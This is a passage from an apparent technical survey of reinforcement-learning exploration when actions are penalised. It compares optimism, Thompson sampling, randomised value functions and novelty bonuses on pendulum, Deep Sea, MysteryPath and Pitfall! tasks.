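Curi and colleagues also prove that, for one class of models (Gaussian processes), the method's average performance approaches the best possible. But the bound grows exponentially with episode length, so it guarantees little for a task with 400 steps, and the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

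### Why Thompson sampling failed

Thompson sampling always returned to the risky option eventually in the previous section's gamble. Its failure with the pendulum surprised Curi and colleagues, who ran six more tests to find the cause.

Three likely causes of the failure had little effect. The networks had not become too similar, since their disagreement about the next step did not shrink. Training every network on all the data, instead of dividing it among them, gave much the same results. Larger ensembles helped only slightly. With 20, 50 or 100 networks, Thompson sampling found a swing-up in one run out of five at $\rho = 0.1$, and never at 0.2.

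When either of two other kinds of approximate model replaced the neural networks, Thompson sampling still failed whenever the reward penalized torque, while optimistic planning still found the swing-up. Thompson sampling's plans had low simulated returns, so the planner was failing to find a worthwhile plan even in the sampled model, rather than finding plans that looked good there but failed in reality.

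The most informative test was to plan separately with each of the five networks in the ensembles that H-UCRL had learned after one, five and ten episodes. After the first episode, planning with the best single network always gave a return of zero, although optimistic planning with all five always found an imagined swing-up. At $\rho = 0.1$, a single network was good enough after ten episodes but not after five. At $\rho = 0.2$, no single network was good enough within ten episodes.

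Curi and colleagues' explanation is that one network may make optimistic predictions about the lower part of the swing and another about the upper part, while no network is optimistic about the whole swing. H-UCRL can combine favourable predictions from step to step, but Thompson sampling has to use one network for the whole episode. To cover every combination of five predictions over just ten steps, an ensemble would need $5^{10}$ networks, nearly ten million. The failure therefore comes from approximating Thompson sampling with a small ensemble. Exact Thompson sampling would draw from the full range of plausible models, including some in which the swing-up works, but nobody knows how to do that efficiently for models like these.

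### When optimism makes no difference

The other tasks help separate the effect of the action cost from that of the reward's shape. In *Reacher*, a simulated robot arm with seven joints has to move its hand to a target. When the reward fell with the squared distance to the target, all three methods did equally well at every action cost. Curi and colleagues then gave the same arm a sparse reward, which was close to zero unless the hand was near the target. H-UCRL did better than the other two methods on this version, particularly at higher action costs.

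Under the first reward, an arm that doesn't move loses points at every step because it is away from the target, and every small movement in the right direction reduces the penalty. Under the sparse reward, an idle arm loses almost no points and gets little information about which way to move.

Half-Cheetah earns reward for its forward speed, so even slow movement earns some reward. H-UCRL still learned faster than the other methods at every action cost, including zero, so its advantage is not limited to tasks with sparse rewards. Running requires six joints to work together, and Curi and colleagues take this result as a sign that optimism also helps with complicated dynamics. At the highest action cost they tried, a weight of 1, greedy planning and Thompson sampling got stuck at much lower returns. These are averages over five runs, so the size of each gap is less certain than the overall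 pattern.

### A bonus large enough to pay for the effort

Another form of optimism is an exploration bonus, which needs no imaginary controls. In *PC-MLP*, Song and Sun (2021) tested one on Continuous Mountain Car. Their method learns a model of the dynamics and plans to maximize the ordinary reward plus a bonus for states and actions unlike those already experienced. The bonus is proportional to a coefficient $c$ and shrinks as experience accumulates.

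The method reached the best possible performance after a few updates of its model. The model-based methods it was compared with failed completely, settling for the smallest possible motor cost. One of them, a version of a planner called PETS, left the car in the valley even though it had access to the true dynamics, which specify exactly how the car responds to every force.

That result shows that not knowing the dynamics isn't the only obstacle. A planner also has to search for a good sequence of forces. PETS samples sequences at random, keeps the best and samples again near those. If no sampled sequence reaches the hilltop, the best ones are those with the smallest forces, so the next round of samples has a smaller mean and spread. This is probably the same shrinkage that stops a policy gradient learner, except that it happens inside the planner's simulations.

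With $c = 0$, meaning no bonus, the agent minimized its motor cost and never climbed. With $c = 1$, it behaved identically, and the two learning curves overlap. Only larger coefficients worked. Song and Sun hypothesize that the motor cost outweighs a weak bonus, so the agent never explores beyond the area around the start. This makes sense because a planner compares the total reward of each plan, and a bonus smaller than the motor cost of reaching an unfamiliar state doesn't change which plan it chooses.

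The right size also depends on the task. On a simulated walker with frequent rewards, $c = 0.1$ did better than no bonus, but $c = 1$ was already too much and the agent explored at the expense of walking. A coefficient that is too strong for one task can thus be too weak for another, and the designer may not know which case applies until after some training runs. A large bonus does little lasting harm if it fades. In the Mountain Car test, the average bonus fell to nearly zero within the first few rounds of training. (Another option, charging for effort only after the agent has learned the task, changes the cost instead of adding a bonus.)

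### Later methods, from 2024 to 2026

Action costs still hindered widely used algorithms in more recent tests. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) added one to three simulated tasks: a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a walker. The cost was $K$ times the size of the action, which penalizes small actions more than Mountain Car's squared cost, where tiny forces add almost nothing. If actions follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $s$, the expected cost is about $0.8Ks$, so the incentive to reduce the spread stays constant as the spread shrinks.

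SAC struggled with these costs, especially on the cart and the walker, even though its entropy bonus keeps its actions random. A version of SAC with a second bonus, for *information gain*, did best. This bonus rewards actions whose results the agent's model can't yet predict. One competing method adjusted the weight of its exploration bonus automatically, but it soon reduced the weight to zero and then acted greedily. An automatic rule can therefore remove the bonus before the agent has found any behavior worth exploiting.

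Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, simplified H-UCRL itself. Their method plans with the model's average prediction and adds the model's uncertainty to the reward:

$$\text{planning reward} = r + \lambda\,\sigma(s,a)$$

The planner no longer needs imaginary controls, so training on a pendulum task took 30 minutes, compared with 90 for H-UCRL. The method also performed better, and it is simple enough to be practical for agents that learn from camera images. The researchers added it to Dreamer, a leading algorithm for such agents, and penalized actions in two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and spinning an object with a finger. Ordinary Dreamer failed at both, while the optimistic version earned much higher returns with about 10% more computing time. On some tasks without action penalties, however, ordinary Dreamer learned faster, probably because the bonus was larger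 than those tasks required.

The same group also tested the idea on a real radio-controlled car, which had to learn to drift into a parking space in 20 attempts per run. The reward was sparse, given only near the target. A greedy version of the learning method succeeded in one run out of five, and in the other four the car ended up staying at its starting position. The optimistic version learned the manoeuvre. Its bonus started at a moderate level and fell steadily to zero by the tenth attempt, leaving only the ordinary reward.

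Both of these bonuses depend on an estimate of uncertainty, which requires training several networks. Mete and colleagues avoid the need for this estimate by training the model itself to slightly favour high-reward outcomes while still fitting the data. In their theory, this bias must shrink as data accumulate so that the model ends up accurate, but slowly enough to overcome the tendency to settle on a poor policy. Their version of Dreamer improved on the original in sparse-reward swing-up tasks with a cart-mounted pole and a two-link pendulum. It also nearly doubled the original's score after 40 million steps on *Private Eye*, an Atari game with sparse rewards, but did not change the score on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

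## Deep Sea: a treasure behind a row of small costs

In the pendulum tests, the action cost determined which methods learned to swing up, but the physics makes it difficult to calculate how much the cost hindered the search. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses a problem called Deep Sea that is simple enough for exact arithmetic.

A diver starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. At every step the diver sinks one row and moves one column left or right, except that a move left at the left edge goes straight down. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and the diver opens it by moving right from there. Reaching and opening the chest takes $N$ consecutive moves right, along the grid's diagonal. A single move left puts the chest out of reach for the rest of the episode.

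Each move right along the diagonal gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, and moves left give zero. If the chest holds treasure, opening it gives a reward of 1. The $N$ moves right subtract 0.01 in total, so the best return is 0.99. Every other sequence of moves returns zero or slightly less. The idle policy here is to always move left.

The agent that controls the diver has two buttons, and the one that means "right" varies at random from square to square, so the agent cannot rely on pressing the same button all the way down. The chest is equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb worth −1, and the agent can find out which only by opening it. If the chest holds treasure, an agent that earns zero has failed to learn, but if it holds a bomb, zero is the best possible return and the idle policy is optimal.

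### What a cost of one per cent does to the search

With $N = 10$, an agent that presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or once in 1,024 episodes on average, and a computer can run that many in moments.

Now suppose the agent learns action values, takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. At first both buttons look equally good everywhere, so its chance of reaching the chest is still 1 in 1,024. Then it moves right from the first square and receives a penalty of 0.001. From then on, left looks better on that square, and the agent moves right there only when it picks that button at random, which happens 5% of the time instead of 50%. This cuts its chance of reaching the chest to a tenth, and the chance falls by the same factor for every further square where the agent learns about the penalty.

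An agent that has come to prefer left on all ten squares needs ten random deviations to the right in a row to reach the treasure. The chance of this is $0.05^{10}$, or about 1 in $10^{13}$, per episode. (An agent with a separate estimate for each square would have no preference at the chest, which it has never opened, so its chance would be about 1 in $10^{12}$.) At a million episodes a second, the first agent would take about four months on average to find the treasure, while pressing buttons at random would take about a thousandth of a second. Costs that add up to 1% of the treasure therefore make the agent's search about ten billion times longer than a random one.

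A smaller cost would have the same effect, because this agent favours whichever action looks better, however small the difference. Another common method, Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of each action depend on how much better it looks. With enough randomness, a difference of 0.001 hardly changes these probabilities, but the agent then explores no better than it would by choosing actions at random.

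Random exploration is impractical on larger grids. With $N = 50$, random presses open the chest on average once in $2^{50}$ episodes, which is about 1.1 quadrillion, or 36 years at a million episodes a second. (Osband and colleagues first write "over a quintillion", which is about a thousand times too high, and later give the correct $10^{15}$.) Yet a diver can reach only 1,275 squares on a grid this size, according to *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The task is hard because the diver must make 50 correct moves in a row without any sign of progress.

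From ten rows upwards, an agent earns more by idling than by moving at random. A random agent makes about one penalized move to the right before it leaves the diagonal. At $N = 10$, this reduces its reward by 0.0010 per episode on average, slightly more than the 0.00098 it gains on average from the treasure, which it rarely reaches.

### Deep exploration

An agent also fails if it explores more selectively, trying an action only when the next step will teach it something. After moving right from the first square once, it knows which button does that and has nothing more to learn there. Moving right also carries a small penalty, so the agent doesn't move right from that square again. Osband and colleagues call this approach *myopic exploration*.

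*Deep exploration* means taking an action because of what the agent might learn several steps later, even if the steps in between cost something and teach it nothing. To see what this is worth, suppose the agent knows the way to the chest but not what it holds. Treasure and bomb are equally likely, so opening the chest earns zero on average, minus 0.01 for the trip. An agent that cares only about the current episode therefore never opens it. But if the chest does hold treasure, every later episode can earn 0.99. With a one in two chance of that, the information is worth 0.495 per later episode, so even one more episode is enough to justify the trip. (This assumes that the contents stay the same. If they can change, one visit doesn't settle the question for good.)

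The gambler with several rounds left faced a similar calculation, but could get the information by playing once. The diver has to take ten small penalties before learning anything about the chest.

An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise, much as H-UCRL assumed favourable dynamics for the pendulum. Under that assumption, moving right from the first square is worth 0.99 and moving left is worth 0, so the agent has a reason to keep moving right despite the small penalties. It moves right wherever it knows the correct button, and guesses where it doesn't. A wrong guess takes the diver off the diagonal but reveals the correct button for that square. The agent learns the button for at least one more square per episode, so it opens the chest within about $N$ episodes, and in about half that on average because half its guesses are right.

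### Sampling a set of values and following it for an episode

In a small grid, the optimistic assumption is obvious, but in larger problems an optimistic agent usually has to calculate how uncertain each of its estimates is. Ishfaq, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* that this takes a lot of computation, or is even intractable, when the agent estimates values with something like a neural network.

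Osband and colleagues use *randomised value functions* instead. A value function is the agent's full set of action values. The idea adapts Thompson sampling. Instead of a plausible win rate, the agent draws a plausible value for every action in every square. The basic algorithm, *randomised least-squares value iteration* (RLSVI), repeats these steps:

1. Gather the record of every move so far: the square, the action, the reward and the next square.
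2. Add a random number to each recorded reward, and draw a random starting value for every action in every square.
3. Fit action values to the altered record, working backwards from the bottom row. The target for each action is its altered reward plus the value of the best action in the next square. An action that the agent has never tried keeps its random starting value.
4. Take the action with the highest value in each square for one whole episode.
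5. Add the new moves to the record, discard the sampled values and start again.

Let $v$ be the variance of the noise on each reward and $\lambda$ the variance of the starting values. If the agent has tried an action $n$ times, the randomness that the algorithm adds to its value has variance

$$\frac{v}{n + v/\lambda}$$

This is $\lambda$ for an untried action and shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The sampled values therefore vary most where the agent has the least experience. An agent that instead deviates at random 10% of the time does so regardless of experience, and keeps testing actions that past trials have shown to be bad.

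The backward calculation in step 3 lets the agent accept the small costs of moving right. Suppose the agent knows everything about a ten-row grid except what is in the chest, and for this episode it draws a random value of 0.8 for opening it. Moving right one square earlier is then worth 0.799, after subtracting the cost of 0.001. The square before that gives 0.798, and so on back to the first square, where moving right is worth 0.791. Moving left is worth 0, so the agent goes right all the way. If it had drawn −0.8, it would have gone left and drawn again for the next episode.

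The cost hardly discourages this agent, although it made the search by random deviations fail. If the random value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it has a 49.6% chance of exceeding the 0.009 needed to cover the earlier moves, compared with 50% if there were no cost. The agent compares the cost once with the value of the whole trip, whereas random deviations have to overcome it separately on each square.

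This works only if the agent keeps the same sample for the whole trip. If it drew new values on every square, it would need about ten favourable draws in a row, and its chance of reaching the treasure would again be roughly one in a thousand. Osband and colleagues note that a Bayesian method from 1998 redrew at every step and so did not explore deeply. But an agent that keeps its sample can't use what it learns until it draws again, as Guo, Ho and Singh (2025) explain in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*. This hardly matters in short episodes, but in long ones they suggest drawing new values at intervals.

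Osband and colleagues' analysis gives the following learning times for $N$ rows. The times for random deviations apply when the agent is equally likely to press either button, so an agent that has learned to prefer left would need far longer.

| How the agent explores | Expected episodes | $N = 10$ | $N = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best-looking action | No limit | Never | Never |
| Looks only for information from the next step | No limit | Never | Never |
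| Random deviations | About $2^N$ | 1,024 | 1.1 quadrillion |
| Optimism | At most about $N$ | 10 | 50 |
| Randomised value functions | At most about $2N$ | 20 | 100 |

Randomised values take up to twice as long as optimism because only about half of the samples favour the chest.

### Why the random starting values matter

It is not enough to vary the data, for example by training several networks on different random selections of the agent's experience, a technique called *bootstrapping*. Before the agent has opened the chest, its experience consists entirely of zeros and small costs. Every selection from it does too, so nothing in the data would lead any of the networks to predict treasure. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, explains that the networks then tend to agree about places the agent has never visited.

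The random starting values provide that reason, as long as they vary enough. In Osband and colleagues' tests, too little variance could prevent learning, but even a very large variance did no harm. For neural networks, they add the output of a fixed, random network to that of each trained network, so that the predictions still differ where there are no data. Guo and colleagues tested an earlier bootstrapping method without this addition, using 20 networks on a ten-row grid. It kept falling short of the best return, probably for the reason Vashishtha gives.

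### How deep the methods get

Osband and colleagues measured *regret*, the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. They counted a grid as learned at the first episode where the average regret so far was below 0.5. On grids with ten rows, RLSVI did better than UCRL2, an established optimistic method, but slightly worse than *posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (PSRL), which applies Thompson sampling to a complete model of the grid.

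RLSVI learned on grids of up to 50 rows with the help of features, which are numerical descriptions of squares and actions. The researchers constructed these features so that the correct values could be expressed exactly. They also tested, on grids of 5 to 50 rows, a version that uses neural networks and needs less computation. It keeps 20 networks, each trained on a differently altered record, and picks one at random for each episode. At 25 rows, using more than about 20 networks brought little further benefit.

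Ensembles probably do better here than they did with the pendulum because, once the agent has learned the first few squares, a network only has to overvalue the next unknown move rather than many moves. The backward calculation then carries that value to the start.

Guo and colleagues strengthened the incentive to avoid moving right. In their version with $d$ rows, each move right carries a penalty of $1/(100d)$, and each move left earns a reward of the same size. The safe policy of always moving left now earns just under 0.01 instead of zero. For each episode, their Bayesian method draws a set of action values that agrees almost exactly with every reward and move it has observed. They tested it on grids with up to 40 rows.

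The methods differ a lot in how quickly their learning times grow:

| Method | Growth of learning time | Effect of doubling the rows |
|---|---|---|
| RLSVI, separate value for each action and square | Roughly $N^5$ | 32 times longer |
| RLSVI with helpful features | About $N^2$ | 4 times longer |
| Guo and colleagues' method | $d^{3.4}$ to $d^{3.6}$ | 11 to 12 times longer |
| PSRL in Guo and colleagues' tests | $d^{6.8}$ | 111 times longer |
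| Vashishtha's method | $N^{1.45}$ | 2.7 times longer |
| Random button presses | $2^N$ | 1,024 times longer, from 10 rows to 20 |

The growth rates come from different versions of the task, so they can't be used to rank the methods strictly. PSRL was the strongest method in Osband and colleagues' comparison with ten rows, but performed poorly in Guo and colleagues' version. Vashishtha's method, from October 2026, needs only one network. It adds invented observations to the real ones, and the invented ones serve the same purpose as RLSVI's random starting values. It solved grids with up to 50 rows.

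Guo and colleagues' method needs relatively few episodes but a lot of computing, because each update takes longer as the data accumulate. Finding values that fit the observations so closely is also difficult. In *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026), a standard sampling method had trouble reliably identifying the best policy on a grid with only five rows when the values had to fit the data closely.

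Newer optimistic methods avoid some of the heavy computation. Ishfaq and colleagues sample several sets of values and use the highest value for each action. If each sample has a 50% chance of favouring the chest, at least one of five will favour it 97% of the time. On a grid with ten rows, this did about as well as a method that calculates uncertainty explicitly. In *Value Bonuses*, an agent that adds an exploration bonus to its value estimates reached all 1,275 reachable squares of a grid with 50 rows.

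### Is the grid rigged?

Deep Sea is designed to defeat random exploration, so that method's failure is expected. The test is still useful because it is simple in other respects. The grid has few squares, every move has a predictable result, and a single visit to the chest reveals its reward, so neither noise nor a shortage of memory can explain an agent's failure. The remaining difficulty is making a long series of moves before receiving any reward, and Deep Sea measures how quickly that difficulty grows as the series gets longer.

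Random deviations are often more useful in real tasks than in Deep Sea. A robot that takes a wrong step can usually step back, and many tasks reward partial progress.

Most real tasks also have far too many states for an agent to learn each one separately, so it has to generalise from one state to others. The scrambled buttons remove most of the benefit of generalising. When Osband and colleagues made the same button mean "right" everywhere, a neural network's random initial settings could give it the best policy before any learning. A network that pressed the same button on every square would have an even chance of going straight to the chest, compared with 1 in 1,024 for random presses. Generalisation could also do harm if a network learned about the cost on the first few squares and then avoided moving right on every square.

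Deep exploration can also require too many trials. *Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) observes that large systems generally still use random deviations, because these are simple and limit how often the system departs from its usual behaviour. Methods such as Thompson sampling keep searching widely until they have resolved their uncertainty, which may take an impractical number of trials when there are a huge number of possible actions. Osband's alternative departs from the usual policy only for actions that promise enough improvement, giving extra weight to those the policy would rarely choose. On Deep Sea, it had lower regret than PSRL at the sizes he tested, so a more selective search can still explore deeply.

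Osband and colleagues' 2017 experiments also include a task with continuous motion, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. Each push subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and each step with the pole upright and steady near the middle of the track earns 1. An episode lasts about 1,000 steps, so pushing throughout loses 10, which ten steps of balancing make up for. A standard deep learning agent that explored by sometimes acting at random learned to stay motionless, however slowly the researchers reduced its randomness. An ensemble of 20 randomised value functions with the same network design learned to swing the pole up and balance it. Versions with simpler value functions failed, so the agent needed a good enough network as well as deep exploration.

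## A hidden path on which wrong steps cost points

In Deep Sea, every move towards the treasure carries a penalty. A designer could instead penalize only mistakes. An agent that has mastered the task would rarely be penalized, but a beginner has to make mistakes to find out what they are. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) measures the effect of such a penalty in a maze called MysteryPath.

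*Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) describes the maze as one of several memory tests. An invisible path, 7 to 14 tiles long in their tests, crosses a small grid from a start to a goal. If the agent steps off the path, it falls and goes back to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode, which lasts at most 128 steps, and changes in the next one. The agent therefore has to try steps, remember which ones were safe and retrace them after each fall.

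In the basic version, reaching the goal earns 1 and falling has no penalty. Malegaonkar and colleagues added a version that subtracts 1/128 for each wrong step. They argue that the best policy is the same in both versions because an agent can avoid every fall. This claim is slightly too strong, because the path is invisible and new in each episode, so even a perfect player must sometimes guess.

Trying to reach the goal still clearly earns more than zero, so an agent that earns zero in this maze has failed to learn. The best agents trained with the penalty fell about seven times per episode, losing 0.05 in reward, and reached the goal in about 65% of episodes. Their average return was about 0.6. With the training discount factor of 0.995, it would be nearly 0.3 even if every success came at the last possible step.

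### Six networks at zero

Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six kinds of neural network. GRU and LSTM are long-established designs that carry a fixed-size memory from step to step. RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer designs with more memory capacity, and the sixth network has no memory. All six learned with PPO, a common policy gradient method, under the same settings. Each had ten training runs of 20 million steps, and its score is its average success rate in tests during the last fifth of training.

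Without the penalty, the five networks with memory reached the goal in 14% to 20% of test episodes, and the one without memory in 6%. With the penalty, the success rate of every network was 0.00.

Even this small penalty may make idling the better option early in training. An agent that falls 14 times in an episode loses 0.11 points, so it must reach the goal in more than 11% of episodes to do better than idling. The networks with memory barely exceeded that rate after 20 million steps without a penalty, so an agent that has just started learning is probably far below it.

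### Random behaviour without exploration

In the training logs, the median number of falls per episode was zero for the last 80% of training, and episodes ran to the full 128 steps. The critic's error in predicting the return was also close to zero. A return that is always zero is easy to predict, so the low error is weaker evidence than usual that the agents understood their task.

The policy's *entropy*, which measures how random its choices are, stayed high, unlike in Mountain Car, where the penalty for effort reduced it. MysteryPath penalizes only steps off the path, so training makes those steps rare but leaves the agent free to choose at random among the rest. PPO's entropy bonus also rewards this randomness.

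*Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) lists the maze's four actions as moving forward, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. An agent that chooses evenly among the last three never leaves its starting tile, yet its entropy is $\ln 3/\ln 4$, or 79% of the maximum. (Malegaonkar and colleagues describe the actions as moves in four directions, which would probably leave fewer free choices at the start.)

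High entropy is therefore not evidence that an agent is exploring. Entropy measures how varied the actions are, but exploration depends on where they lead. The number of different tiles reached per episode would be a better measure. In this maze the number of falls also works, because an agent is unlikely to explore an invisible path without falling.

The problem can also be visible in the reward curve. In *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross a road in the arcade game *Frogger*. The agent gained 400 points for reaching the far side and lost 20 for dying, and nothing else affected the reward. It lost points at first and then settled at zero, which the researchers attribute to a preference for taking no action. Its break-even probability was only 20/420, or one successful crossing in 21 attempts.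 With a different reward that penalized waiting and rewarded progress, the same agent eventually learned to cross.

### Two bonuses for reaching new places

Malegaonkar and colleagues then added an exploration bonus, using two existing methods. *E3B*, from *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), compares each observation with the earlier ones in the same episode:

1. A network turns the observation into a list of numbers, called features. It learns them by predicting which action led from one observation to the next, so they tend to describe things that the agent can affect.
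2. The method fits an ellipse to the features of the observations so far. The ellipse is wide in directions that the agent has covered often.
3. The bonus is the squared length of the new observation's features, measured relative to the width of the ellipse in that direction.

If every tile had a separate feature of length 1, the bonus for a tile that the agent had already visited $n$ times would be $1/(n+k)$, where $k$ is a constant. With $k = 1$, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. The count resets each episode, so the bonus doesn't disappear as training goes on.

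*NovelD* gives the agent a bonus for crossing from familiar to unfamiliar territory. To measure novelty over the whole of training, it trains one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is large for observations the agent has rarely seen. The bonus is the next observation's novelty minus a set fraction of the current one's, or zero if the result is negative. The agent receives it only the first time an observation occurs in an episode. Otherwise, according to *BeBold* (2020), an earlier version of the method, the agent could collect bonuses by going back and forth across the boundary.

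The researchers multiplied each bonus by 0.03 and added it to the reward. The success rates were as follows.

| Network | No penalty, no bonus | No penalty, E3B | No penalty, NovelD | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty, E3B | Penalty, NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
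| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With either bonus, the penalty made little difference to RetNet and GatedDeltaNet. GRU and LSTM recovered too, but only to roughly the level they had reached with neither penalty nor bonus. The network without memory gained almost nothing, because it couldn't remember the safe steps it found.

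A small reward for returning to familiar tiles can also confine an agent to them. In another version of the task, wrong steps carried no penalty, but returning to a known tile earned 0.1/128. Collecting this reward forever would be worth at most 0.16 after discounting, compared with 1 for the goal. Without a bonus, success still fell to between 2% and 7% for the networks with memory, and both bonuses reversed the drop. A reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path helped much more, and RetNet reached 75% without any bonus. Adding E3B to that reward lowered RetNet's success to 61%, so a bonus can reduce success when the reward already guides the agent.

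### Whether the bonus has to exceed the penalty

Averaged over all training steps, E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty for a wrong step, while NovelD's was only 0.3 times the penalty. GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with either. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus works by breaking the stagnation and need not exceed the penalty. Song and Sun's Mountain Car results suggest otherwise, since a bonus that was too weak relative to the motor cost had no effect there.

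The averages are inconclusive because NovelD gives a bonus on only some steps. Its average of 0.0023 per step adds up to 0.29 over a full episode, far more than the 0.05 lost to seven falls. If it gave a bonus on 20 of the 128 steps, each bonus would be nearly twice the penalty for a fall. The bonuses were probably even larger early in training, when most of the maze was unfamiliar and agents without a bonus were learning to avoid falls. A wrong step may even earn the bonus directly. *AGaLiTe* (2023) describes a red cross that appears in the maze after a fall, which gives the agent a new image.

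The stagnation account could still be right. Once an agent has reached the goal often enough to learn from it, the reward of 1 alone outweighs a few falls, so the bonus may only need to keep the agent moving until then. Testing this would require measuring the bonus on wrong steps alone, or gradually weakening it while keeping the penalty. Malegaonkar and colleagues varied the bonus only in the version without a penalty, where raising the multiplier from 0.03 to 0.1 made success collapse in both networks they tried, although they ran each only once and for a shorter time.

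It is also unclear whether the stuck agents ever saw the reward. The researchers report that agents without a bonus never reached the goal, while agents with one did so within a few thousand steps. But PPO collected 8,192 steps before its first update, and 11 of the 12 first successes they list came before then. A bonus can't change an agent's behaviour before the first update, so untrained agents without a bonus should have found the goal about as often. If the listed numbers are environment steps, some of the stuck agents probably did reach the goal, but too rarely to learn from it.

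### A second maze with a cost per move

The same researchers tested a movement penalty in a maze called MemoryS13. The agent must look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction, where a guess is right half the time. Each move carried a penalty of 1/845. Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet succeeded about half the time with or without the penalty. The penalty lowered GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2's from 0.86 to 0.79, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

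Malegaonkar and colleagues explain the absence of a collapse by saying that this maze has no free state in which to stay. Yet their appendix describes a free action, "done", that gives the agent just such a refuge. (A uniform step cost would remove it by charging for "done" as well.)

A more likely explanation is that success is easier to reach. An agent that walks to the junction and guesses earns 0.5 on average and loses only 0.02 over a walk of 20 moves, so its average net reward is positive before it has learned to remember anything. In MysteryPath, an agent that guesses its way along the path falls repeatedly and rarely reaches the goal.

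### *Pitfall!*, where agents learned to stand still

Researchers had faced a similar problem years earlier with the Atari game *Pitfall!*, in which the player explores 255 rooms that contain only 32 rewards, and many actions lose a few points. The maximum score is 112,000, or about 3,500 points per reward.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that well-known learning algorithms scored zero or less, even after billions of frames of experience. The agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start. Agents with novelty bonuses didn't score above zero either, at least in tests that included some randomness and no human demonstrations. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to a rescue robot that loses reward for damaging itself and may therefore learn not to look for survivors.

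Reward clipping, which is used to train many Atari agents, probably made matters worse. It keeps each reward between −1 and +1, whatever the original number of points. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) note in *First return, then explore* that clipping gives small rewards too much weight relative to large ones. In *Pitfall!*, a clipped treasure worth thousands of points counts no more than a single small loss.

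Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons why novelty bonuses failed. An agent uses up the bonus in one area, moves on and forgets how to get back to the edge of what it had explored. And when it does try to return, the random actions that it adds for exploration knock it off a long and precise route. Their method, Go-Explore, avoids both problems by repeating these steps:

1. Group similar game situations into *cells*, and keep an archive of every cell reached so far, with the route to it and the score along the way.
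2. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those that seem promising, such as rarely visited ones.
3. Return to it exactly, by restoring a saved state of the game.
4. Take random actions for up to 100 steps, usually repeating the previous action.
5. Add any new cells to the archive. For a known cell, replace the old route if the new one has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

Small losses hardly hinder this search. When two routes lead to the same cell, the search keeps the one with the higher score, but a route that loses points stays in the archive if it is the only known route to a cell. Every cell also keeps some chance of being selected. And since the search uses random actions instead of a learned policy, it can't learn to stand still.

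The search produces fixed sequences of actions, which fail as soon as the game varies. A second phase therefore trains a neural network with PPO, starting near the end of a successful route. When the network matches the route's score from there, the starting point moves further back. The game varies randomly throughout this phase, so the final policy can cope with variation.

How well the search works in *Pitfall!* depends on how it defines cells. The 2019 version first defined them by shrunken images of the screen. It found 22 rooms and collected no reward, probably because many places in the game look almost identical. The search found all 255 rooms once it defined cells by the player's position and room number.

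*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) scored above zero without that information, using a bonus based on how the current situation compares with the agent's recent experience. Its test was easier because it left out *sticky actions*, a standard source of randomness in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action.

| Method | Information about position and room | Mean score |
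|---|---|---|
| Earlier learning algorithms | No | 0 or less |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | Yes | 59,494 |
| Never Give Up, 2020 (no sticky actions) | No | 8,400 |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | No | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | Yes | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, 2020, without restoring saved states | Yes | 20,093 |
| Average human | – | 6,463 |

The version that doesn't restore saved states trains a policy to travel back to the chosen cell. It can therefore be used in environments that can't be saved and reloaded, but it scores much lower. It may also be safer for tasks with real hazards. A search in a game without randomness can settle on a route that works only by luck, such as running across a busy highway when there is a bridge nearby, and later training won't make that route reliable.

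*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes *Pitfall!* as largely unsolved with sticky actions unless the agent has human demonstrations or special knowledge of the game. Without such knowledge, Go-Explore scored 6,954 points, which is more than the average human but only about 6% of the maximum. *TopoExplore* (2026), a newer exploration method, also uses the game as a test, and its cells again include the room number.

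## One maze under different reward scales

MysteryPath and *Pitfall!* differ in layout as well as reward, so comparing them can't show how much reward matters by itself. An imaginary maze can keep the same layout while only the reward values change.

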